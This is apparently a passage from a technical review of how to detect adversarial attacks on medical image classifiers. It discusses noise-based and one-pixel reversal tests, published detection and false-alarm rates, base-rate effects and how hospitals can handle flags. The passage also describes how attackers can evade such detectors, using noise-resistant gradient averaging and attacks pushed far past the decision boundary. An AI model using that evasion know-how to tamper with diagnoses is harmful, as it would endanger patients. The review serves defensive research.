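The test images came from three public datasets: children's chest X-rays (pneumonia or normal), brain MRI scans (tumour or none) and retinal photographs (any disease or none). The classifiers, all with two classes, were versions of ResNet50V2, InceptionV3 and ViT-B16, a transformer. Their accuracy on clean images ranged from 89% to 99%. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool. The first three had limits between 0.001 and 0.01 on the change to each pixel. Each attack stopped as soon as the class changed.

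On average, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked scans with a false alarm rate of 3.0%. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate, averaged over the four attacks.

| Network | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1%, 2.5% | 97.9%, 2.2% | 93.0%, 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3%, 3.7% | 98.1%, 1.8% | 93.7%, 4.4% |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2%, 4.0% | 94.1%, 2.2% | 89.0%, 2.3% |

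The weakest single result was for FGSM attacks on ResNet50V2 with retinal photographs, where 81.7% were detected with 4.6% false alarms. The strongest was for DeepFool attacks on the same network with brain MRI, where 99.8% were detected with 1.1% false alarms.

The best noise level depended on the network and the type of scan, with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.05. For DeepFool it was only 0.01, because DeepFool makes smaller changes. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska seem to have compared the levels on the test scans, which would make the results somewhat optimistic. A hospital also can't adjust the noise to an attack it doesn't know about. A detector in use has a single false alarm rate, whatever the attack, but for ResNet50V2 on chest X-rays the reported rate was 1.0% in the DeepFool test and about 3% in the other three.

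### Scans missing from the main result

The main result excludes scans that the classifier misclassified before any attack, and attacked scans whose prediction did not change noticeably. Excluding failed attacks is defensible because the diagnosis stays correct, but it removes many scans. FGSM changed the class of 71%, and DeepFool changed only 62.6% on InceptionV3.

Excluding misread scans is harder to justify. A hospital's detector will receive them, and many probably lie near the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the prediction. The false alarm rate in daily use is therefore likely to be higher than 3.0%.

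A separate test on chest X-rays with the ResNet-based classifier included failed attacks and used a hand-picked threshold. The last row of this table follows from the other two by subtraction.

| Scans | Number | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scan within 0.2 of the correct answer | 429 | 98.0% | 1.8% |
| All scans | 624 | 86.1% | 3.0% |
| The remaining scans | 195 | 60% | 5.4% |

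The higher figure, 98.0%, applies to scans that the model classified correctly and with high confidence before the attack. Selecting them requires the clean version of each scan and its correct diagnosis, and a deployed detector has neither. It could only use the model's confidence on the scan it receives, which the attack has already changed.

In these experiments that confidence was probably low for many attacked scans, since the attacks stopped once the class changed. Flagging low-confidence scans might have caught many of them, but the paper doesn't report how well this would have worked. Low confidence also inflates the noise score. If noise moves the logit by 0.5, the probability moves by 0.12 from a starting point of 0.5, but by only 0.006 from 0.99. Some of the apparent sensitivity to noise may therefore just reflect closeness to the decision boundary.

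### Why noise would favour the old class

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that weak noise barely changes the scan but overwhelms the attacker's much smaller alteration. To support this, they compared images before and after adding noise, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The index was 0.84 for a clean scan and 0.14 for the attacker's alteration on its own.

This explanation is incomplete, because noise adds to the alteration without removing it. If the margin $m$ is linear near the attacked image $\hat{x}$, with slope $w_i$ for pixel $i$ and noise $\eta_i$, then

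$$m(\hat{x}+\eta) = m(\hat{x}) + \sum_i w_i\,\eta_i$$

$m(\hat{x})$ still includes the attack's full effect. The noise term is as likely to be positive as negative, so it would push the image deeper into the wrong class as often as back towards the original one.

The noise term would also be small. Its standard deviation is $\sigma\|w\|_2$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. For a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, with slopes of 0.02 in either direction and $\sigma = 0.03$, the standard deviation is 0.13. The dense attack in the earlier example changed each pixel of such an image by only one grey level, but it moved the margin by 3.9. Its effect is much larger because the attacker's changes all push the margin the same way, while random changes mostly cancel out.

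In a linear model, a rule that flags only shifts away from the predicted class could catch at most half of attacked scans. The detector caught about 95%, so something other than a linear margin must produce these shifts. For BIM attacks on brain MRI with InceptionV3, the paper reports that nearly every attacked scan moved towards its original class, while clean scans moved in no particular direction.

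Curvature could do it. For small noise, the average margin is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[m(\hat{x}+\eta)] \approx m(\hat{x}) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial x_i^2}$$

If the wrong class's lead curves downwards in most directions around the attacked image, noise lowers it on average. The curvature can be slight because its effect adds up over every pixel. With 50,176 pixels and $\sigma = 0.03$, an average second derivative of −0.044 lowers the lead by about 1. An attack that climbs to a narrow peak in the lead would end at such a point.

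In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) attacked CIFAR-10 photographs with PGD and mapped the predictions around them. The attacked images lay in a cone-shaped region of the wrong class, surrounded by the original class. Their average L2 distance to the decision boundary was 0.37, compared with 0.27 for clean images, so by distance alone they would have seemed slightly harder to flip. The noise test still caught 99.1% of attacked images on the paper's most accurate CIFAR-10 network, with a false alarm rate of 0.2%. On five ImageNet networks it caught at least 99.6%, with false alarm rates of up to 1.9%.

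A general drift could also look like a return to the old class. If noise made every scan look slightly more diseased, an attacked scan that really shows disease would move back towards the right answer. Diseased scans made up 79% of the retinal test set and 63% of the X-ray test set. Drift alone can't explain a 95% detection rate, because attacked healthy scans would move further from the right answer, but it might contribute. Roth and colleagues correct for drift by subtracting the average shift on clean images for each pair of classes. The two-standard-deviation rule in the radiology paper has no such correction.

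### Resistance to an informed attacker

The radiology paper claims that nobody could craft an adaptive attack against its detector, arguing that noise-resistant attacks are hard to make. It reports no test of this claim.

An attacker can start by continuing PGD after the class changes, as Finlayson and colleagues did. A more careful attacker can design the image to withstand noise. Roth and colleagues tried this by averaging the gradient over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step. On their most accurate CIFAR-10 network, detection fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, even with a higher false alarm rate of 4.5%. On two other networks, detection was still 75.5% and 81.3%.

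Those results may still be too favourable. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) criticizes the noise test for relying on peculiarities of images made by standard attacks, which other adversarial images may not share.

Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, propose an even simpler noise test for medical images, which flags an image if its class changes after noise is added. Their attack alters a retinal photograph until the network's internal features resemble those of a photograph from another class. On one dataset, the attack cut accuracy from 81% to about 5%. They found that the altered images were much more sensitive to noise than the originals, but they give no detection or false alarm rates.

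### Noise against a directed search

The noise test runs the classifier nine times, once on the original image and once on each of eight noisy copies, while a full one-pixel search by differential evolution runs it about 40,000 times. In *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Arvidsson, Al-Mashahedi and Boldt (2023) ran searches with this limit, which took about 14 seconds per 32-by-32 image on an older graphics card.

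Noise also requires less access to the classifier. It needs no gradients and, unlike differential evolution, works when the classifier returns only class names, because an operator can count how many noisy copies change class.

Random noise measures how the prediction behaves on average around the image, while a pixel search measures the largest effect a few well-chosen pixels can have. In a linear model, noise typically shifts two margins by the same amount if their gradients have the same L2 size, even if a few pixels carry all the influence in one image and every pixel shares it in the other. Only a pixel search would tell the two images apart. A good result for noise therefore doesn't show that a few-pixel search would work equally well.

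Noise is particularly weak against sparse attacks. Arvidsson and colleagues made one-pixel attacks on nine CIFAR-10 classifiers, then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the attacked images and classified them again. Across the nine classifiers, noise restored the correct class for 994 of 3,336 attacked images, or 30%. Replacing every pixel with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood restored it for 66%. They conclude that noise at prediction time is not a workable defence against one-pixel attacks.

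They attribute this to noise leaving the altered pixel nearly unchanged. In the attacks of Su and colleagues, that pixel had moved by about half its range, so an extra 5% makes little difference, while a median filter removes an isolated outlier entirely. The radiology paper similarly acknowledges that weak noise would hardly affect patches added to a scan.

The 30% leaves out images that noise moved to another wrong class, so it is not a detection rate. The attacks were also harder to undo than those in the radiology study, because they kept lowering the true class's probability until it fell below 5% or the search ran out of generations. Arvidsson and colleagues did not measure how often noise or smoothing changed a correct prediction on images that were not successfully attacked, so the false alarm rates are unknown.

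Morimoto and colleagues compared random noise with a second attack as ways to recover an adversarial image's original class. For noise, they made 25 noisy copies of each image and took the most common predicted class. For the second attack, they used FGSM, extended until the class changed. The table shows how often each method recovered the original class, using the best of five noise sizes for the noise figures.

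| First attack | Noise, CIFAR-10 | Second attack, CIFAR-10 | Noise, ImageNet | Second attack, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.0% | 99.2% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| BIM | 79.7% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| DeepFool | 69.6% | 100% | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| JSMA | 58.9% | 99.4% | 89.1% | 99.9% |
| LocalSearch | 17.0% | 91.1% | 42.1% | 98.1% |

LocalSearch is a black-box attack that greedily changes a few pixels at a time. Random noise performed worst against LocalSearch on both datasets, consistent with the one-pixel results. The second attack still recovered over 90% of the images.

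Morimoto and colleagues expected noise to succeed about half the time on images near a flat boundary, because half of all directions lead back across it. The much higher rates for some attacks suggested to them that the wrong class forms a bulge into the original class, so most directions lead out of the bulge. This agrees with the cones Roth and colleagues describe.

On CIFAR-10 images attacked with LocalSearch, the second attack's direction was almost unrelated to the one that would have undone the first attack (a cosine similarity of 0.001, where 1 means exactly opposite to the first attack). Its perturbation was also about 160 times smaller in L2 norm than the first attack's. If few-pixel searches behave the same way, a reversal test doesn't have to find the attacker's pixels, since changing other influential pixels can also move the image back across the decision boundary.

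According to a second-hand account by Arvidsson and colleagues, work on OPA2D, a framework for one-pixel attacks, showed that an attacked image tends to return to its original label when it is attacked again. They cite detection rates of up to 100% and defence rates of 93–95%. If this account is right, OPA2D resembles a reversal test more than a detector that only looks for odd pixels does.

### Which class a flip reaches

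If a two-class classifier read the clean scan correctly and an attack changed the result, any flip restores the right diagnosis. Recovering the diagnosis is therefore no evidence that the test has identified anything about the attack. All the classifiers in the radiology study had two classes, and the study leaves to future work whether noise restores the original class when there are more than two.

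With more than two classes, the flip may end in a class that is neither the original nor the one the attack produced. A classifier that assigns one of five grades to diabetic eye disease could move from "moderate" to "mild" or to "severe", and only one of these can be the original grade. Picking one of the other classes at random would be right 25% of the time with five classes and 11% with ten.

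An operator can often do better than this without searching at all. Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, guessed the original class from the adversarial image's label alone. They attacked a set of known images and recorded where each class ended up. For images that landed in class $j$, they calculated a score for every possible original class $k$:

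$$p_j^k = \frac{1}{1+n_j}\left(\frac{1}{D} + \sum_{x \to j} p(k \mid x)\right)$$

Here $D$ is the number of classes, $n_j$ is the number of images that ended up in class $j$, and $p(k \mid x)$ is the probability the classifier assigned to class $k$ before the attack. The guess for a new image with label $j$ is the class with the highest score.

On handwritten digits attacked with FGSM, this guess matched the original class for 40% of images, compared with 11% by chance. On photographs of 365 kinds of scene, where chance is about 0.3%, it was right for about 16% of images after FGSM and 15–19% after DeepFool. Attacks without a target often end in a class that already scored highly for the original image. With DeepFool on a ResNet-50, 66% of the wrong classes had originally ranked second.

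Attackers can weaken this pattern. When the target class was random, the guess did no better than chance. When Li and colleagues required FGSM to give the wrong class a probability above 90%, the share of correct guesses on one network fell from 15.8% to 8.3%. They suggest that the attack has to move to less obvious classes to reach such a high probability.

A second attack uses the image itself and does much better. For attacks without a target, Morimoto and colleagues recovered the original class in at least 91% of cases across three datasets, seven first attacks and three second attacks. With DeepFool as the second attack, the recovery rate on CIFAR-10 fell when the first attack aimed at a less likely class, as the next table shows. Its columns give the classifier's ranking of the target class on the clean image.

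| First attack | Second choice | Third choice | Fifth choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.6% | 27.1% | 12.2% |
| BIM | 99.4% | 93.6% | 84.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.7% | 93.4% | 84.5% |
| JSMA | 99.5% | 89.1% | 75.8% |

FGSM made far larger changes than the other attacks. For targets the classifier had ranked fifth, its changes had an average L2 size of 9.2, compared with 0.4 for BIM. The further an image has moved, the more likely the second attack is to reach another class before the original one. The second attack can also start in the wrong direction, even when the original class is nearby.

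Roth and colleagues found that adding noise raised the probability of the original class faster than that of any other class, but generally not enough to make it the prediction. They got better results by using the direction of the shift. A second classifier, trained on the shifts of all classes, gave the correct class for 92.7% of PGD images on their most accurate CIFAR-10 network. A pixel search could provide similar information if it recorded which other class gains the most probability as pixels change, even if the prediction doesn't change within the pixel budget.

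The restored class is at best the classifier's original answer, which may itself be wrong, so even a perfect reversal would bring back some wrong diagnoses. After an FGSM attack on one scene classifier, the guesses from Li and colleagues' method matched the original prediction for 15.8% of images but the true class for only 12.4%. That classifier was right about only 47% of clean photographs.

### A flip on a clean scan

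If the search flips the class of a correctly classified clean scan, it has attacked that scan. The new class is wrong, however many classes there are, and this case cannot be distinguished by the flip alone from the recovery of an attacked scan. If the software automatically adopted the new class, it would change a correct reading of pneumonia to "normal" without any attacker.

Morimoto and colleagues measured this effect by combining their method with the iteration-counting detector from *Attack as Defense*. The second attack ran only on images the detector flagged, and changed their class. Depending on the dataset and settings, the detector wrongly flagged between 3.6% and 17.3% of clean images, so accuracy on clean images fell to between 96.4% and 82.7%. The setting with the fewest false alarms caught only 77.5% of attacked images, averaged over four attacks.

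With two classes, a flip reverses every answer, right or wrong. If the classifier had correctly read 90% of the clean scans that the detector wrongly flagged, adopting the flipped class would leave only 10% correct. The real share might be lower than 90%, because easily flipped scans are often borderline and the classifier misreads them more than usual, in which case flipping would correct more mistakes. A hospital would do better to send the flagged scan to a radiologist and keep the flipped class as a note on what an attacker may have wanted to hide.

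## Clean images that also flip

If the reversal test uses the same search as an attack, its false alarm rate at a budget of $k$ pixels equals the attack's success rate on clean images when changing up to $k$ pixels. Studies of few-pixel attacks on medical images therefore also show how often the test would flag unaltered scans. These studies mostly attacked images that the classifier had classified correctly, so the false alarm rate may be higher in daily use, which also includes misclassified scans.

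### Few-pixel attacks on medical images

Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, covered the most types of image. They trained a ResNet-50 on each of five public image collections, resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels and searched for flips with differential evolution. Each search used at most about 10,000 queries, a quarter of Su and colleagues' limit. On two-class chest X-rays, changing one pixel flipped 64% of normal images to "pneumonia" but no pneumonia images to "normal". On OCT scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section, changing one pixel flipped 62% of normal scans to a disease label.

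In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) attacked an IBM network that detects mitoses (dividing cells) in small patches of breast tissue. They kept only patches that the network classified correctly with at least 90% confidence. Changing one pixel flipped the classification of 3,407 of 5,343 mitosis patches (64%) and at most 173 of 80,725 normal patches (0.2%).

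The paper itself reports success rates of 91% and 84%, because it excludes every patch on which the search stopped after its first generation. An evaluation of a detector has to include those patches, because the detector would not flag an image if the search stopped early without a flip. The 173 is also doubtful, because the paper reports a median mitosis score of 0.31 for the attacked normal patches. If 84% of them had ended above 0.5, the median would also be above 0.5.

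Many of the successful pixels were bright yellow and easy to see. Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen's follow-up on the same network, *Color-Optimized One-Pixel Attack Against Digital Pathology Images*, penalized colours that differed from those of the eight neighbouring pixels. Between 10% and 20% of 1,771 mitosis patches still flipped, but none of 2,849 normal ones did.

*Attacking medical images with minimal noise* describes a method that adds random noise to a diseased scan until the class flips, then undoes pixel changes for as long as the class stays flipped. Successful attacks changed an average of 30 pixels in emphysema X-rays, 18 in skin lesion images and 11 in retinal photographs. The minimum was 11 pixels for the X-rays and 7 for the other two types.

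In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Understanding Systems*, Paul, Schabath and colleagues (2020) ran the one-pixel attack on a classifier that predicts from lung scans whether a nodule is malignant. The attack lowered its accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. If its accuracy on clean images was 80%, a loss of 3 points means that about 4% of the correctly classified nodules flipped.

| Source | Images | Network | Pixels changed | Share flipped |
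|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | Skin photographs, 224×224 | ResNet-50 | 1 | 4–80%, by class |
| Tsai and colleagues | Chest X-rays, normal to pneumonia, 224×224 | ResNet-50 | 1, 2, 3 | 64%, 66%, 70% |
| Tsai and colleagues | Chest X-rays, pneumonia to normal, 224×224 | ResNet-50 | 1, 2, 3 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Tsai and colleagues | OCT, normal to any disease, 224×224 | ResNet-50 | 1, 2, 3 | 62%, 66%, 69% |
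| Tsai and colleagues | OCT, disease to normal, 224×224 | ResNet-50 | 1, 2, 3 | 0–3%, 0–3%, 1–3% |
| Tsai and colleagues | COVID-19 X-rays, normal to any disease, 224×224 | ResNet-50 | 1, 2, 3 | 21%, 23%, 22% |
| Tsai and colleagues | COVID-19 X-rays, normal to any disease, 224×224 | DenseNet-121 | 1, 2, 3 | 18%, 17%, 16% |
| Tsai and colleagues | COVID-19 X-rays, disease to normal, 224×224 | ResNet-50 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.5–4%, 2–5%, 2.5–4% |
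| Tsai and colleagues | Chest X-rays, any change in 14 findings, 224×224 | ResNet-50 | 1 | 85–95%, by finding |
| Korpihalkola and colleagues | Breast tissue, mitosis to normal, 64×64 | Modified ResNet-50 | 1 | 64% |
| Korpihalkola and colleagues | Breast tissue, normal to mitosis, 64×64 | Modified ResNet-50 | 1 | At most 0.2% |
| Korpihalkola and colleagues | Same, mitosis to normal, inconspicuous colour | Modified ResNet-50 | 1 | 10–20% |
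| Korpihalkola and colleagues | Same, normal to mitosis, inconspicuous colour | Modified ResNet-50 | 1 | 0% |
| *Attacking medical images with minimal noise* | Emphysema X-rays, 224×224 | ResNet-50 | Up to 10 | 0% |
| *Attacking medical images with minimal noise* | Skin lesions and diabetic retinopathy, 224×224 | ResNet-50 | Up to 6 | 0% |
| Paul and colleagues | Lung nodules on CT | Convolutional network | 1 | 2–3 points of accuracy |

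### Why the rates differ so much

Flip rates vary partly because the studies defined a flip differently. The X-ray system with 14 findings has the highest rates because any change to its list of findings counted, even adding one finding to a correct list. Of the 357 successful attacks on its diseased scans, 156 removed every finding. Tsai and colleagues also trained this network without any normal scans, which may help explain why 95% of the normal scans flipped.

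The low rates for diseased OCT and COVID-19 scans have the opposite bias. Those searches counted only flips to "normal", while a reversal test would also count flips from one disease to another. The 0% for pneumonia doesn't have this bias, because that classifier had only two classes.

The classifier's margins probably explain much of the difference between the two directions. In the follow-up study of breast tissue, the median mitosis patch had a mitosis score of 0.98, a logit margin of 3.9, and the median normal patch had a score of 0.00001, a margin of 11.5. In the first study, when the search got past its first generation, changing one pixel typically moved a mitosis patch's logit by about 5. A change of that size would flip the typical mitosis patch but not the typical normal one. Korpihalkola and colleagues suggest another reason, that the network responds to large dark blobs, which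 a single pixel can't reproduce.

A bias towards one class could have a similar effect. The two-class X-ray network of Tsai and colleagues recognized every pneumonia scan but only 65% of normal ones, so it probably had small margins on many of the normal scans it got right. The OCT network doesn't fit this pattern, because it recognized practically all normal scans and 62% of them still flipped.

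Skin photographs show how much the rate can vary within one classifier:

| Class | Share of collection | Correctly classified | Flipped by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanocytic nevi (moles) | 67% | 95% | 4% |
| Vascular lesions | 1% | 75% | 10% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5% | 74% | 32% |
| Actinic keratoses | 3% | 62% | 41% |
| Benign keratosis | 11% | 61% | 41% |
| Melanoma | 11% | 56% | 16% |
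| Dermatofibroma | 1% | 35% | 80% |

Apart from melanoma, the classes that the network recognized less well flipped at least as often as those it recognized better. *Image Adversarial Example Generation Method Based on Adaptive Parameter Adjustable Differential Evolution* reports a similar tendency for networks trained on everyday photographs, where few-pixel attacks usually succeed more often against less accurate networks.

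The overall flip rate depends on the mix of patients. A simple average over the seven skin classes is 32%, but weighting each class by its share of the collection gives 13%, because moles are common and rarely flip. Tsai and colleagues found it easier to turn benign skin images into diseased ones (83 flips) than the reverse (61 flips). However, 60 of those 83 flips came from dermatofibroma, a rare class with only about 23 test images, so the team must have attacked some images repeatedly unless it also used training images. Weighting the classes by their share of the collection reverses the paper's conclusion, since about 5% of benign images would flip to a disease and 16% of diseased images would flip to a benign class.

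Resolution matters less than it first appeared from tests on everyday photographs. *Pixle* (2022) reports that searches limited to five pixels reversed the classification of 65% of CIFAR-10 images, 21% of TinyImageNet images, which are twice as wide and high, and 48% of the much larger ImageNet photographs.

The share of clean images that flip also depends heavily on the quality of the search. On the DenseNet, 18% of normal scans flipped when the search could change one pixel, but only 16% when it could change three. A complete search would find at least as many flips with three pixels, because it could still change just one. The three-pixel search evidently missed flips because it had to set nine numbers instead of three with the same number of queries. A better search would probably raise most of the rates that Tsai and colleagues report. Similarly, the pixel counts in *Attacking medical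 images with minimal noise* are probably too high, because its method only thins out the initial noise and doesn't search for more influential pixels elsewhere.

All the networks in the table are convolutional. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, reviewed 32 studies and found almost no standardized measurements on vision transformers. They warn against concluding that transformers are safer or more vulnerable. In one medical result they list, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 88% to 69% under a one-pixel attack, so at least about 22% of the correctly read images flipped.

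### Which pixel budgets are usable

If a hospital accepts false alarms on at most 5% of clean scans, a one-pixel budget would meet that limit for lung nodules, and for moles and normal breast tissue when they are counted as separate classes. For emphysema X-rays, even a ten-pixel budget would meet it with the search used in that study, but might not with a stronger search. One pixel gives false alarms on 13% of the skin collection as a whole, and on more than 60% of normal chest X-rays and OCT scans. These rates can't be reduced by lowering the budget, because one pixel is the minimum.

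Allowing three pixel changes instead of one raises the share of clean images that flip by at most 7 percentage points in the X-ray and OCT tests. If a classifier's flip rate is acceptable with one pixel, it may also be acceptable with three, but the hospital would have to check this with the search method it intends to use.

The predicted class can matter more than the number of pixels the test may change. In the two-class X-ray test, every scan the network called "normal" was normal, and changing one pixel flipped 64% of them. A flip is therefore very weak evidence of tampering when the result is "normal". Among 100 clean pneumonia scans, none flipped. An attacker could turn 64% of normal scans into "pneumonia" by changing one pixel, and a complete one-pixel search would turn all of these back. A flip is therefore much stronger evidence of tampering when the result is "pneumonia".

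It is still not proof, because 12% of that network's pneumonia results were normal scans it had misclassified. Nobody tested whether those scans flip, so the false alarm rate among pneumonia results could be anywhere from about 0% to 12%.

On this network, the test could work well against a clinic that alters healthy scans to show disease and justify treatment. It would probably work less well against someone who alters a scan to hide pneumonia, because most clean images classified as "normal" also flip.

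An operator can also restrict the pixel values. With a penalty on conspicuous colours, the proportion of mitosis patches that flipped fell from 64% to between 10% and 20%. But the restriction would make a real attack harder to reverse, particularly if the attacker's pixel gave the wrong class a large margin.

Software cuts each tissue slide into many patches, so false alarms accumulate. If 0.2% of normal patches flip, a slide with 1,000 of them would produce about two false alarms. A detector that flags a whole slide when a single patch flips would therefore flag most slides.

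### Fragile scans without an attacker

Early and borderline disease is the most obvious source of clean scans that flip, because its margins are small. The breast tissue results support this, since the search made progress only on normal patches to which the network already gave a slightly raised mitosis score. It got past its first generation on only 205 of the 80,725 normal patches, and those 205 had an average mitosis score of 0.048 before the attack. In the follow-up's random sample, 99% of normal patches scored below 0.0074.

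Even the correct label can be uncertain in such cases. Tsai and colleagues showed their images to a chest physician, who thought that one X-ray labelled "infiltration" was normal and that the labeller had probably mistaken muscle for disease. A classifier trained on such labels learns a partly arbitrary boundary, and scans close to it can flip in either direction.

Adjacent severity grades probably cause flips for the same reason. Diabetic eye disease worsens gradually, but a grading system divides it into steps, so a patient between "mild" and "moderate" is close to a boundary however good the photograph is. The skin results show a similar pattern between diseases that look alike. Of the 16 melanoma images that flipped, 11 were reclassified as moles, and 24 of the 41 flipped actinic keratosis images were reclassified as basal cell carcinomas. To reduce these alarms, an operator could count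 only flips that would change the treatment, such as those that cross the grade at which a patient needs a specialist.

Blur, poor exposure and movement can also shrink the margin, but equipment faults can have a more direct effect. Tsai and colleagues point out that a faulty instrument or a processing error could accidentally change a single pixel, much like a one-pixel attack. Flagging such a scan would correctly identify a problem with the image, even though nobody had attacked it.

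Scanners unlike those in the training data are another likely source of false alarms. A new machine may produce different contrast or noise, and the classifier's margins on its images may be smaller or less meaningful. If false alarms rise after a hospital installs a scanner, the hospital should suspect the scanner first and set a new threshold using clean images from that machine.

A flag on any of these scans means that the prediction is fragile, though the prediction may still be correct. In the first study, every breast tissue patch was classified correctly with at least 90% confidence, but 64% of the mitosis patches still flipped.

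### How many flags are real attacks

Even a low false alarm rate produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If a share $\pi$ of all images are adversarial, and the detector has detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$, then the share of flagged images that are adversarial is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

On medical scans, the noise test detected an average of $d$ = 94.8% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged an average of $f$ = 3.0% of clean ones. Suppose 1 image in 10,000 is adversarial. A million images would then include 100 adversarial ones, and the detector would catch about 95 of them. It would also flag 3% of the 999,900 clean images, or 29,997. Of the about 30,092 flagged images, only about 1 in 317 would be adversarial.

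In a million images, if 1 in 100 is adversarial, the detector catches 9,480 of the 10,000 attacks and wrongly flags 29,700 clean images. About 1 flag in 4 is now correct, although the detector hasn't changed.

The next table adds two one-pixel reversal tests, using false alarm rates from the results of Tsai and colleagues and the most favourable assumption, that both tests catch every attack.

| Detector | Correct flags if 1 in 10,000 images is adversarial | Correct flags if 1 in 100 is adversarial |
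|---|---|---|
| Noise test, 94.8% detection, 3.0% false alarms | 1 in 317 | 1 in 4 |
| One-pixel test, skin collection, 13% false alarms | 1 in 1,301 | 1 in 14 |
| One-pixel test, X-rays with a "normal" result, 64% false alarms | 1 in 6,400 | 1 in 64 |

A hospital that classifies 200 scans a day would get about six flags a day from the noise test. If 1 scan in 10,000 were adversarial, the test would catch one attack roughly every 53 days. Staff who check 300 flags in a row without finding an attack will probably stop taking them seriously.

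For half the flags to be correct at that attack rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one clean image in 10,500. To set a threshold that strict with the ranking rule, the hospital would need more than 10,000 clean scans.

Nobody knows what share of medical images are adversarial in practice. It may be far below 1 in 10,000 in an ordinary hospital and much higher among claims from a provider that an insurer already suspects. A flagged image deserves more attention in the second case.

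### What a clinic can do with a flag

The most useful response to a flag is to have a radiologist read the scan, since a radiologist can usually make the right diagnosis without knowing whether anyone tampered with it. This also helps with borderline and blurred scans, which will make up many of the flags. Ideally, the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the classifier's answer, because a confident wrong answer could influence the reading.

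The chest physician whom Tsai and colleagues interviewed said that doctors look at several images of a patient from different angles, along with the medical record. Altering one image may therefore have little effect unless the attacker alters the others too. He was concerned only about disease that the classifier labels normal, because a patient with a false disease result is likely to get further tests that correct the mistake. A hospital that followed this advice would check flagged "normal" results first, but on the X-ray and OCT classifiers those results have the most false alarms.

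Comparing the scan with the archived original is the best way to establish tampering. If the archive holds a copy from before the alteration, subtracting one image from the other shows which pixels changed. The hospital first has to resize and compress the archived copy the same way as the scan, because these steps also change pixel values. The comparison won't help if the attacker altered the image before it reached the archive, or also altered the archived copy.

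Comparing a scan with the stored original takes so little computation that a hospital could do it for every scan instead of only flagged ones, and it would then have less need for a detector. An insurer would have to get the original from the clinic that submitted the image, and a flag could give it a reason to ask.

A second model can help if its architecture and training data differ enough from the first's, since attacks transfer less well between dissimilar networks. Suppose the two models disagree on 80% of the attacked scans that the noise test flags and on 10% of the clean ones. If the hospital follows up only the disagreements, 1 in 41 of the scans it follows up would be an attacked scan, instead of 1 in 317. The gain is likely to be smaller in practice, because borderline scans are overrepresented among flagged clean scans and two models often disagree about those.

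An insurer can also look at how many of a clinic's images the noise test flags. If the clinic sends 500 clean images, the test should flag about 15. If the clinic has altered 50 of the 500, the test should flag about 61. The insurer couldn't tell from any single flag whether that image was adversarial, but the total would stand out. The insurer should compare the clinic with others that use similar equipment and see similar patients, since an old camera could also raise the number of flags.

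## Attacks the test misses

The reversal test flags scans whose classification flips easily, so an attacker can evade it by producing a scan whose classification is hard to flip. The test can also miss an easily flipped classification if its search for pixel changes is too weak.

### Attacks that go past the boundary

An attack that keeps altering the image after the class changes gives the wrong class a large lead. Confidence is high and changing a few pixels can't remove the lead, so the test returns "not flipped" and the low-confidence flag stays off.

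In *Attack as Detection*, Zhao and colleagues measured how much harder a second attack becomes as this lead grows. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs with increasing values of $\kappa$, the lead it aims for, and counted the iterations BIM then needed to change each image's classification again. The second column shows the confidence a two-class model would have at each lead.

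| $\kappa$ | Two-class confidence | L2 size of first attack | Iterations to flip again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.41 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.52 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.67 | 17.3 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.82 | 24.5 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.99 | 34.4 |

Making the first attack 2.4 times as large increased the number of iterations the second one needed by a factor of 25. If pixels had the same effects as in the two-class example, removing a lead of 8 would take 37 pixels, far more than a five-pixel budget allows.

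Some re-attack detectors may still catch high-confidence attacks. At $\kappa = 8$, the CLEVER estimate of distance to the boundary was 0.13, still below the 0.385 that *Attack as Defense* gives for clean CIFAR-10 images, though the networks may differ. A test that stops after changing five pixels could not use that gap, but a detector could if it compared each image with clean ones.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten other detectors and found that many also missed attacks, even when the attacker didn't know which defence was in use. For confident predictions, a hospital could add a test that makes mild changes to the whole image, such as Kalita and Singh's, which remained useful against PGD images that the model classified confidently.

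### Dense attacks

A dense attack can give the wrong class a large lead with changes that nobody would see. Suppose again that changing every pixel by one grey level moves the margin by 3.9. For the X-ray with 0.80 confidence, which flips with four pixels, this erases the original lead of 1.4 and puts the wrong class 2.5 ahead, with more than 90% confidence. Flipping the attacked X-ray then takes 10 pixels, or 29 if the attack changes every pixel by two grey levels. A five-pixel test would flag the clean X-ray and pass both attacked versions.

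The test still works against a dense attack, which changes many pixels, if the attack stops at the classifier's decision boundary. For attacks that go further past the boundary, a detector trained to recognize the pattern they leave across the image works better.

### Patches and altered anatomy

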